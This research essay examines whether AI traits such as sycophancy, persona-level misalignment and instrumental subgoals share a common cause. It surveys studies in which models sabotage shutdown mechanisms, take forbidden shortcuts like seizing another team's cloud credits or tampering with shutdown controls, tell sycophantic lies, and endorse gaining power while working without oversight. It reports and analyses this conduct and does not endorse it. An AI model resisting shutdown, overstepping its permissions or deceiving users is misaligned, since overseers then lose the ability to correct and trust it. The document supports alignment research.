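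Two behaviors can also share heads without sharing a direction. Pandey found that agreement on matters of opinion, where no answer is correct, used many of the same heads as agreement with factual errors, but the directions were almost at right angles (cosines below 0.14). This is possible because one group of heads can write several kinds of information. Two behaviors with a low cosine may therefore still use the same heads, and using the same heads doesn't establish that they share a cause.

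### A general factor with specific ones beneath it

A shared part and separate parts can exist together. Psychometricians describe this with a hierarchical factor model, in which a behavior $i$ belonging to facet $k$ depends on a general factor $g$ and a facet factor $s_k$:

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + \kappa_i s_k + \varepsilon_i$$

If the factors are independent, behaviors from different facets correlate at $\lambda_i\lambda_j$, and behaviors from the same facet correlate at $\lambda_i\lambda_j+\kappa_i\kappa_j$. Changing a facet factor affects only that facet, while changing the general factor $g$ affects all of them.

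In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked two samples of nearly 300 people each to read a conversation and rate the chatbot on eight statements. The ratings formed three facets (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement), and a one-factor model fit worse. A general factor still accounted for an estimated 70 percent of the variance in total scores in one sample and 61 percent in the other.

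Much of that general factor probably came from the experiment. The researchers used system prompts to instruct some chatbots to flatter and agree and others to challenge the user, which moved all the facets at once. In the first sample, the instruction correlated with uncritical agreement at about 0.74 and with obsequiousness at about 0.68, calculated from the group differences. That alone would make the two facets correlate at 0.74 × 0.68, or 0.50, and the observed correlation was 0.61. Among chatbots with the same instruction, the correlation drops to about 0.22. In the second sample, it drops from 0.49 to about 0.27.

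In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a comparable hierarchy inside models. They trained classifiers to tell true from false in five domains, such as logic, fiction and ethics. Each classifier worked well in the other domains but barely beat chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer to match the user's. A classifier trained on every domain at once did well on all of them. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked in only one domain, and some directions worked in several domains but not all.

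The split was smaller before post-training, so post-training may have widened it. A classifier trained on other kinds of truth ranked a sycophantic lie above an honest answer 74 percent of the time in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 62 percent of the time in the post-trained version. Chance would be 50 percent.

A general direction that a classifier can read may still have no effect on the model's behavior. When Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama on factual questions, most domain-specific directions slightly improved its preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly worsened it. They suggest that the general direction could be a sum of specific ones, like the direction made from four independent behaviors in the earlier example. However, the test favored the specific directions, because many of them came from factual data and the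 general one also reflected sycophancy.

### From one refusal direction to many

Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found that one direction in a model's activations governed whether chat models declined requests. Strengthening it made them decline even harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), later found several directions that each affected refusal. They counted two directions as independent only if the directions were at right angles and intervening on one left the model's activity along the other almost unchanged. This is a better test of independence than right angles alone, because later layers can mix directions that start at right angles.

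In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, vague questions and tasks that a model cannot do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Strengthening any of the directions made models refuse more requests of all kinds, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they refused. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a style or subject, which is again a hierarchical pattern.

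Khindkar and Povarova separated the decision to refuse from its wording. They took questions about a model's own instructions, which it already declined to answer, and added the direction for harmful requests. The model still declined, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. They considered whether refusal involves two independent circuits or two detectors that feed one shared circuit. They favored independent circuits because the directions mattered at different depths, but two detectors could also operate at different depths and feed the same circuit later.

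### What separate controls imply

Because praise and agreement can be controlled separately, no single mechanism directly produces both, but they could still share an earlier cause. For example, a general readiness to please could set the level of both in ordinary conversations. Steering praise wouldn't reveal this, because it comes close to setting the behavior directly, which leaves any earlier cause unchanged. To test for a common cause, researchers would have to look for a state that occurs before the two mechanisms separate and check whether praise and agreement stop correlating when that state is held fixed. Earlier success in steering "sycophancy" as a whole doesn't provide this evidence because, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, a direction calculated from mixed examples can move separate behaviors together.

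A network account is easier to refute, because it predicts that forcing a model to praise the user will make it agree more. The small cross-effects are evidence against strong links between praise and agreement, at least within one reply. Praise could still increase agreement over several turns, if a model that has just called the user brilliant becomes less likely to contradict them. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering agreement did not change praise in long conversations, but they did not report whether steering praise changed agreement. A simple test would be to write praise into an earlier turn and measure later agreement.

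Unless researchers find such links, the formative reading fits the name "sycophancy" better than the network reading does. It requires only that researchers count both praise and agreement as sycophancy, whether or not the two are connected. Like total cholesterol, a total sycophancy score can hide opposite effects. In Rehani and colleagues' first sample, people trusted obsequious chatbots less (a correlation of −0.26) and excited ones more (0.24), and the total score was almost unrelated to trust (−0.08). Even under a formative reading of the whole trait, some of its parts can share a common cause. The opinion heads may well be a common cause of several forms of sycophantic agreement, in which case disabling them would fix those forms together and leave flattery unchanged.

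## Do models inherit trait correlations from characters in human text?

Models seem to inherit some of their trait correlations from the people and fictional characters in their training text. A network that predicts text has to learn which traits go together in a person, so fine-tuning that strengthens one trait may also strengthen the traits that usually accompany it. Traits that are correlated in people because they influence one another could also have a common cause in a model, if the model represents the whole set with one internal quantity. The inheritance is only partial and depends on how developers train the model.

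### The persona selection model

The best-known statement of this idea is *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit earlier writers with the basic ideas. On their account, a network learns in pretraining to predict text about real and invented people, which it can't do well without representing their beliefs, aims and habits. Suppose Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue this story plausibly, the network must represent David's ambition. It learns to write as a great many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which supplies the model's side of each conversation.

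On this account, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. A programmer who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably not an ethical, competent helper and may well be malicious. Training on such code therefore makes the Assistant more likely to be malicious on other subjects too. The account also covers odder results, such as models that were trained to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

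### An example with two characters

Suppose a network represents only two characters who might be the Assistant. One is a dutiful helper, with a probability of 90 percent, and the other is an ambitious schemer, with a probability of 10 percent. The schemer takes unnecessary administrator rights 60 percent of the time and disables a stop script 50 percent of the time. For the helper, the figures are 5 and 2 percent. Before fine-tuning, the model disables the script with probability

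$$0.1(0.5)+0.9(0.02) = 0.068$$

Developers now train it on one example in which the Assistant takes rights it doesn't need. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the schemer becomes

$$\frac{0.1(0.6)}{0.1(0.6)+0.9(0.05)} = 0.571$$

The probability of disabling the script rises to 0.571(0.5) + 0.429(0.02), or 29 percent, although the example had nothing to do with shutdown. A second example of the same kind raises it to 47 percent.

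If the user had asked the Assistant to take the rights, both characters would probably have done so, say 90 percent of the time for the schemer and 85 percent for the helper. The example would then be almost no evidence of scheming, and the probability of disabling the script would rise only from 6.8 to 7.1 percent. The account explains in the same way why training on insecure code requested for a security class did not misalign Betley and colleagues' models. Developers can use this effect through inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts to request the bad behavior explicitly so that it no longer implies a bad character.

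The example is a reflective model whose latent variable has two values. It also implies that spillover alone cannot raise shutdown resistance above 50 percent, the schemer's own rate, however many power grabs the developers train on. To raise it further, training would have to change the schemer. Marks and colleagues allow for this, since post-training refines a persona as well as selecting it. They also discuss the stricter view that fine-tuning is roughly just this kind of Bayesian updating, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

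### Villains in web text

If misaligned models draw on characters from pretraining, the features that control misalignment should respond to text about such characters. Vetter and colleagues tested this with 23 features that had caused misalignment when used for steering. They ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated each feature. Many of the top pages were about fictional villains, manipulation or domination, and often came from fan sites and opinion blogs. Other features responded to mockery, or to talk of getting around restrictions, on almost any subject.

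Most of the features that caused misalignment shared a theme, the pursuit of power and control. But the three strongest in one model, Gemma 2, made it misbehave in different ways. One produced fantasies of world rule, another rigid rules about gender, and the third calls for mass mobilization. The model seems to have several bad characters available, which need not have the same traits.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on the pages themselves. When an editing model cleaned up the human-written pages and presented them as an assistant's answers, at most 4.6 percent of the trained models' answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, misalignment reached 10.4 percent with far less incoherence. New questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0 percent in the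 same model. Both the content of the training text and its form therefore affect misalignment. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant's role. A web page about a villain would do this poorly because it gives no reason to think the villain is the Assistant.

All this is indirect evidence about where the features came from. Developers do not publish their training data, so the pages came from an open collection of similar text, and a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it.

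### Changing how training text depicts AI

A direct test is to change the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only what the text said about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and stories. AI systems behaved badly in one model's artificial documents and well in the other's.

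They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, was always one that would serve many goals. The artificial documents covered situations from about two thirds of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered (%) | Other scenarios (%) |
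|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The differences partly persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary-text model, which a simple version of the persona account would not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

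This is good evidence that models learn how an AI assistant behaves partly from what people write about AI, but much weaker evidence that they learn traits as a package. The added documents covered the whole range of behaviors, with about 2,800 documents for each scenario, so a model could have learned separately to accept shutdown and to leave resources alone. The misalignment rate combines these behaviors, so it would look the same either way. A better test would add only stories about AI systems that accept shutdown and then measure resource acquisition. The researchers also trained each model only once, because of the cost.

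Documents about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The two-character example may explain why. If such documents cut the schemer's initial probability from 10 percent to 1 percent, one power grab in the fine-tuning data would raise it to 11 percent and a second to 59 percent. The lower starting probability would delay the change by about one example, and fine-tuning sets usually contain thousands.

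Putting a character into the pretraining text may not be enough to make a model behave like that character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) included material about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1 percent on a test of the intended values, against 49.3 percent for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the eventual gap appeared only after post-training tied the persona to the model's answers. This fits the two-step account, in which pretraining supplies the characters and post-training selects among them.

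### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three open models could play. They prompted each model to answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles. The largest component was similar in all three models, with roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical ones such as bard and ghost at the other. The model's ordinary assistant was almost at the extreme of the reviewer and consultant end.

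The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the ordinary assistant in a model's activations. Moving activations toward the assistant end made models much less likely to comply when a user assigned them a harmful character. Moving activations the other way made models more willing to claim to have lived a human life or to speak like a mystic.

A version of the axis exists before post-training. When the researchers added the direction to base models, the models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists or consultants, and less often with a religious purpose. Self-descriptions became more friendly and helpful. Post-training apparently built the Assistant partly out of helpful human characters. The other trait changes differed between the two models. Gemma's characters became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

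The axis is a plausible common cause of the Assistant's usual good conduct. It is a poor candidate for a drive for power, because a model far from the Assistant can play many different characters, and its behavior depends on which one it plays. Lu and colleagues found that models farther from the Assistant end in one turn tended to give more harmful answers in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

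### Different languages, different assistants

Even the Assistant is not quite the same character in every language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated the axis in each of 31 languages for one model, Qwen3-32B. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Measurement noise explains little of the Swahili gap. Two separate calculations agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, and correcting for this noise raises the Swahili figure only to about 0.41.

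The axis was generally more like the English one in languages with more text on the web (a rank correlation of 0.774). Text in each language may depict assistants and AI differently, so the model learns somewhat different characters. Post-training data could also differ between languages. Yoo and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not test either explanation. They also used machine translations of all the prompts.

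Across nine languages, steering the model away from the Assistant along a language's own axis made it give harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. The axes may therefore differ more than the mechanisms they act on, much as two differently trained models can develop the same misalignment in different ways.

### How a predictor can turn a cluster into a latent variable

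Human traits may well form networks in which they influence one another, as Borsboom proposed for symptoms and Cramer and colleagues for personality. A language model learns from descriptions of the result rather than taking part in that process, and it is trained only to predict those descriptions. A latent variable can predict them as well as a network can, because the two can be statistically equivalent.

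The Ising model with equally strong links shows how this could happen. Suppose a text has already revealed some of a person's traits. Let $S$ be the sum of the revealed traits and $T$ the sum of the others, with each trait scored +1 or −1 as before. The part of the formula that ties the traits together is then

$$\sigma(S+T)^2 = \sigma S^2 + 2\sigma ST + \sigma T^2$$

The first term is the same whatever the remaining traits turn out to be, so it has no effect on the prediction. What is left gives

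$$p(\text{remaining traits}\mid\text{revealed traits}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{\text{remaining}}\mu_i x_i + 2\sigma ST + \sigma T^2\Big)$$

The revealed traits affect this only through $S$. A network of 20 traits has 190 links, but a predictor needs to store only the single number $S$, however many traits have been revealed.

That number is a common cause inside the predictor. If fine-tuning or steering raises it, the predictions for all the remaining traits change together. The person has no corresponding quantity, only traits that influence one another. So the traits of a model that plays such a character could have a common cause, even though the same traits form a cluster in people.

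With a common cause of this kind, forcing one behavior would change others, because a text predictor treats whatever it reads as evidence about the character it is writing. If a researcher writes an unnecessary power grab into the record of a run, the model becomes more likely to continue as the schemer, and so more likely to disable the stop script. The earlier prediction that forcing one behavior leaves the others unchanged under a shared source therefore fails for models that infer their own character from what they have just written. Researchers could still distinguish the accounts by holding the internal quantity fixed.

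### Evidence that models compress human traits

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models 816 people's answers to 20 Big Five questions and had them predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, resilience and coping. The correlations between the predicted scores closely followed the human ones but were stronger. For Gemini 2.5, each increase of 0.10 in the human correlation between two of the nine questionnaires' scales went with an increase of about 0.14 in the predicted correlation (a slope of 1.41).

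Liu and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the removal of random error, since people answer carelessly and models do not, but that probably explains only part of it. The average internal consistency of the scales was 0.75 for people and 0.87 for models, so if error were the only difference, the slope should be about 0.87/0.75, or 1.16. Even removing all the error from the human answers would give only 1/0.75, or 1.33. These calculations are rough because internal consistency does not capture every kind of error. Compression would also produce this exaggeration, because a model that derives all its predictions from the same 20 answers leaves out everything else that makes a person resilient in one respect and fragile in another.

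The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. The models typically summarized the 20 answers in a short description, for example of someone sensitive and prone to worry, and based their predictions on it. When the researchers supplied only the description, the pattern of correlations was nearly as close to the human one as it was with the 20 answers. However, a description can cover several dimensions, so this is not evidence for a single latent variable.

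When Zhang and Ma gave newer models extensive data on each person, the models' correlations between the Big Five and other scales also closely matched the human ones (0.96 to 0.98). With that much information, though, a model could reproduce many of the correlations without having learned how human traits correlate.

These studies concern models that imitate particular people. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) comes closer to studying a model's own conduct. It reports personality test results for a model that had learned an invented word in connection with unsafe behavior. Without the word, the model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. With the word in its system prompt, all three scores rose nearly to the top of the scale, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell. Those changes fit the correlations found in people, but extraversion and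 neuroticism also rose together, and in people they tend to be negatively correlated. The word seems to call up something like a stock villain, whose traits need not go together as they do in real people.

### Why the compression may be incomplete

Statistical equivalence allows a network to learn a single latent variable but doesn't require it to. The argument works best when all the links are about equally strong. For the four behaviors linked in a circle, no single number carries all the information, so a good predictor would have to store more than one, which large models have plenty of capacity to do.

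Human text also describes interventions, such as patients taking sleeping pills and feeling less tired, or ambitious people losing their money and giving up. Common-cause and network accounts predict different results in such cases, so a language model trained to predict these stories would benefit from learning the causal links between traits as well. It could then represent a character's traits as a network.

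An apparent latent variable may also be a sum of separate parts, like the direction made from four independent behaviors. Marks and colleagues mention a study by Chen and others in which the direction for "evil" broke down into more specific features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

### How much of a model is its character?

Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". Human trait correlations predicted spillover only weakly overall, but somewhat better (0.41) for the pairs of traits most closely related in people. Hunter and colleagues also point out that the account does not explain why spillover depends on the training method. Its defenders could answer that different methods give the model different evidence about the character. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on finished answers by someone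 else, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers. Defenders would need to predict which traits each method changes for this to be more than an explanation after the fact.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and they describe a range of views about what else a model might contain. At one end, on the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other end, on the shoggoth view (named after a fictional alien creature), the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. On a third view, a simple router chooses which character speaks. They give the example of a model that must deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could play a character who lies or switch to an honest character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system deceives the user although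 no character in it is dishonest. A router rewarded for engagement could similarly choose characters that increase engagement, even if none of them aims to.

Other possibilities lie between these extremes. Another persona could be playing the Assistant, or the Assistant could be a character in a story that is heading toward a bad outcome. Which view is right affects where researchers should look for the source of a trait. Searching only the Assistant's traits would miss a tendency that comes from the router or the plot.

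In one of their experiments, a user's message tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss decides whether it gets a probability puzzle or a request to poison a city's water, and breaks off before the result. When the researchers had the model complete the user's message, it wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model showed no such preference. A pure simulator should not have favored the Assistant's preferred task when writing the user's words. It is hard to tell from this whether the network acquired the preference itself, as the shoggoth view holds, or the Assistant's traits leaked into other characters.

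*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes a more general test. If post-training mainly selects a character, studying the base model should explain much of the post-trained model's behavior, or all of it on the strongest form of the account. Some evidence supports this account. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly adjusts how strongly a model expresses persona directions it already has. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 percent of features were new after post-training. But Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make post-training seem to add less than it does. They also expect that much longer post-training would give models more opportunity to acquire goals that belong to no persona.

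### Are personas individual minds?

A persona that controls many behaviors could be a mind of its own or just a personality that a mind can have. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider three candidates for an individual mind in a language model: the model as it runs in one conversation, the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, or everything in the model that produces a persona across all conversations. They do not choose between these. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to count a whole conversation as one individual, while Jonathan Birch has argued that the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion.

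The main objection to counting personas as minds is that people can change personality without becoming someone else. Phineas Gage became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but most people would say that he survived. Beckmann and Butlin find this objection coherent but not decisive, because a language model has no single body to make it the same individual throughout. The common-cause account does not depend on whether personas are minds, because a personality can be the common source of several behaviors either way.

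Their other proposal matters more for that account. They suggest that a model's personas occupy distinct regions of its activations, and that the model tends to enter these regions and stay in them. Their best candidates are the Assistant and the misaligned persona. A third candidate is a persona that claims to be conscious. After Chua and others fine-tuned a model on 600 short exchanges in which it made this claim, it also began to express dislike of monitoring and shutdown and a desire for autonomy. Hunter and colleagues found that training on claims of sentience raises self-preservation, which fits this pattern. Fiction about conscious machines also links these traits, so the model could have learned them all from stories.

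Beckmann and Butlin also tested how such a persona lasts from one turn to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had begun describing itself as a "ghost in the machine" and moved the stored activations from its earlier turns slightly toward the Assistant, without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model gave the ghostly answer every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a persona active in one turn helps to cause the same persona in the next. A common cause could then last through a conversation by renewing itself, even if the conditions that first produced it were gone.

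## Can instrumental subgoals sustain one another?

An instrumental subgoal is something useful for reaching many different final goals, such as resources or continued operation. Instrumental subgoals could sustain one another only if pursuing one makes an AI system more likely to pursue another. Being useful to each other does not create this link, and recent experiments have barely tested for it. In those experiments, shutdown resistance and unauthorized use of resources depend heavily on the task the system is trying to finish, which suggests that the two behaviors have a common cause.

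### One final goal, many subgoals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, defined as tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. More energy and computing power help it play more or better chess, so it will acquire them, by theft if necessary. It will also protect its goal, because with a different goal it would stop working toward chess.

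Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some intermediate goals improve an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to. By the same reasoning, an agent could acquire resources without any internal mechanism devoted to acquiring them.

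In this form, the argument describes a common cause. Suppose an agent pursues subgoal $i$ whenever

$$V\,\Delta p_i > c_i$$

where $V$ is the importance of the final goal, $\Delta p_i$ is how much the subgoal raises the chance of reaching it, and $c_i$ is the cost. $V$ is the same for every subgoal. If it rises, the subgoals that are cheapest for their usefulness appear first, and if it falls to zero, they all disappear. The agent also has to be a good enough planner to notice that a subgoal is useful.

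The subgoals still need not appear together, because $\Delta p_i$ depends on the situation. An agent that has all the computing time it can use has no reason to rent more, however important its goal is. Chin (2026) similarly argues in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that the apparent self-preservation of current agents comes from pursuing goals with tools and some awareness of the situation, not from a survival instinct.

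### A circle of subgoals

The network alternative starts from the fact that the subgoals also serve each other:

$$\text{resource acquisition}\to\text{continued operation}\to\text{goal preservation}\to\text{resource acquisition}$$

The first arrow comes from Bostrom, who notes that an AI could use extra resources for backup systems and defenses. Each arrow is a means-end relation, in which the first thing helps achieve the second. It becomes a causal link between behaviors only if something in the system or its surroundings carries the influence. The table gives three ways this could happen.

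| Link | Means-end relation | Explicit planning | Learned association | Effects through the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources → operation | Money and servers pay for backups | An agent with a spare server works out that a copy could run there | Characters who hoard in stories also defend themselves | Other teams come to rely on the agent's servers and ask it to stay online |
| Operation → goals | Only a running system can oppose changes to its goals | An agent that expects to keep running prepares for retraining | Characters who refuse to stop also refuse to change | A longer run brings more attempts to correct the agent, and so more occasions to resist |
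| Goals → resources | A stable goal keeps the same resources useful | An agent that expects to keep its goal invests for the long term | Characters who guard their aims also gather the means | The agent's saved notes repeat the goal and lead the next session to buy more |

Planning links instrumental subgoals only through the final goal. An agent that no longer has that goal has no reason to pursue one subgoal for the sake of another, so planning adds interactions among the subgoals but does not replace the final goal as their common cause. Learned associations and effects through the environment could continue to link the subgoals after the final goal is gone.

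Associations can also link behaviors that have no obvious use to the agent. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a human pattern of protecting others.

As in the loop of four behaviors, a change dies out unless the links are strong. If each of the three links in this circle passes on half of a change, only one eighth of a change in resource acquisition returns to it. The circle can sustain itself only if the product of the three link strengths is at least 1, so one missing link breaks it.

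The second link may be weaker than it looks. Bostrom points out that software agents could copy themselves or move between machines, so they may care less about preserving a particular program than about preserving its goal. Such an agent could accept shutdown if its successor had the same goal.

### Three kinds of support

Subgoals can support one another in three senses that are easy to confuse. First, resources and continued operation may each be useful for securing the other, even if the agent has never considered either. Second, success at one may make success at the other easier. For example, a company may hesitate to stop an agent that controls a large budget, even if the agent has never tried to avoid shutdown. Third, pursuing one may make the agent more likely to pursue the other.

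Instrumental subgoals form a network of dispositions only if pursuing one makes the system more likely to pursue another. In the mutualism model of intelligence, it is enough for one ability to make another more effective, as when a better memory directly improves reasoning. But a drive is a tendency to pursue something, so greater success in that pursuit matters only if it changes what the system does next.

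Overlapping tests can make subgoals seem linked when they are not. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that researchers use refusal to shut down as a proxy for power-seeking. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) scores power-seeking separately, but its measures of corrigibility (accepting correction) and survival instinct both cover a model's attitude to shutdown. A model that objects to shutdown will tend to score as less corrigible and as having a stronger survival instinct, whatever causes the objection.

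### Shutdown resistance depends on the task

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown test. Models worked on a series of math problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately. The model complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs when the instructions did not mention shutdown, and in 84 percent when the instructions told it in advance to comply with shutdown. Compliance reached 100 percent when the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority over the math, and it stayed at 100 percent when the researchers added that they would wipe the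 model and replace it with a newer one.

In the most informative condition for the common-cause account, the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini then complied every time, even under the original instructions, as did two OpenAI models in 500 runs each. This fits the common-cause account, which predicts that resistance will disappear when finishing the task reduces $V$ to zero. If the subgoals sustained one another, some resistance should have remained. But the experiment measured only one behavior, and with the task finished, the model no longer faced conflicting instructions.

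Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behavior better than a survival drive. Palisade's clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance, but Google DeepMind confirmed that they worked less well than its own. Gemini's written reasoning also raises doubts about the test. In 33 percent of the noncompliant runs without a warning, and 89 percent of those with one, that reasoning included the possibility that dealing with the shutdown was the real challenge.

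In the discussion below the post, one commenter objects that a model may reason instrumentally and still obey a clear instruction because the instruction outweighs that reasoning. A reply distinguishes narrow instrumental convergence, in which shutdown would interfere with the current task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation instilled by training. The first commenter answers that the classic argument describes the narrow kind, and that a model only has to notice how many tasks it applies to. The experiment fits the narrow kind well but gives little reason to believe in the general kind, which is the one that would count as a lasting trait.

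### Several behaviors in the same models

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models as agents on seven workplace tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbid in most versions of the task. For example, an agent short of cloud credits can take them from another team, and an agent on a machine about to shut down can tamper with the shutdown controls. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent.

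When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task and in one if it didn't. Blocking the official route raised forbidden shortcuts from 4 to 37 runs in 210. Agents therefore respond to how useful the shortcut is, which is $\Delta p_i$ in the inequality. There was no sign that they respond to $V$, since telling them that success was critical left the rate unchanged. Perhaps such statements don't make the task matter more to an agent that is already trying to finish it.

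Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 shortcuts, and on every task they took shortcuts at a higher rate than the other eight models combined. Their tendency to take shortcuts therefore extends across tasks involving resources and shutdown. A general readiness to break rules to get a job done would explain this, with no special role for power or survival.

In a small follow-up, one behavior also persisted without the other. The researchers gave the two Gemini models a policy reminder, a more specific rule or an approved way to report that they were stuck. The models still took the credits in 9 of 18 runs but tampered with the closing machine in none of 18. This difference may only reflect how easy the transfer was, since the models had a tool that solved the problem immediately.

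The benchmark can't reveal a network, because each run offered only one kind of shortcut. No agent had the chance to acquire resources and then use them to resist shutdown. The runs were also too short for an agent's actions to change the environment in ways that later affected the agent. In one task, an agent could leave hidden notes for future sessions, but no later session was run.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its post-training. They used 76 prompts covering six behaviors, including evading shutdown, copying itself and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. The share of answers showing the tested behavior rose from 25.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 percent by the end.

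This rise and fall looks like a single source growing and shrinking, but the rate pools all six behaviors. The changes on individual prompts fit a single source less well. If one source had strengthened and each prompt had a fixed threshold, no prompt should have stopped producing the behavior on the way to the peak, but 6 stopped while 22 started. Scoring errors could account for the six, because the two AI judges agreed on only 55 percent of answers at the peak.

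In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) changed many of these behaviors at once. They fine-tuned models on answers that followed a constitution (a written set of principles) describing either an autonomous, virtuous agent or an agent subordinate to humans. The "virtuous" models more often endorsed gaining power, wealth and new abilities, and working without human oversight. They also resisted more in simulated workplaces where their employer planned to replace them, restrict their tools or require approval for their actions. In the more heavily trained models, the difference was significant in almost every category.

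The virtuous models were less likely than the subordinate ones to help with harmful requests, so the shared change was not a general turn toward bad behavior. But the constitutions discuss autonomy, self-worth and obedience, so the training could have changed each behavior directly. When Hunter and colleagues raised traits one at a time, self-preservation did not change along with power-seeking and resource acquisition.

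### Do prompts and roles explain the results?

Many tests practically suggest the behavior they measure. In one prompt, Alparslan and colleagues had the model organize a climate conference that skeptics might disrupt, and asked for any steps that "humans may not immediately notice". By their count, 41 of the 76 prompts use harmful framing. Three features of the framing explained only about 15 percent of the variation in scores, but that analysis does not show how often the models would behave this way without such prompts.

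*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a 2025 study in which Lynch and others threatened 16 models with shutdown. Harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. The review adds that neither of the two self-preservation studies it covers tested resource acquisition.

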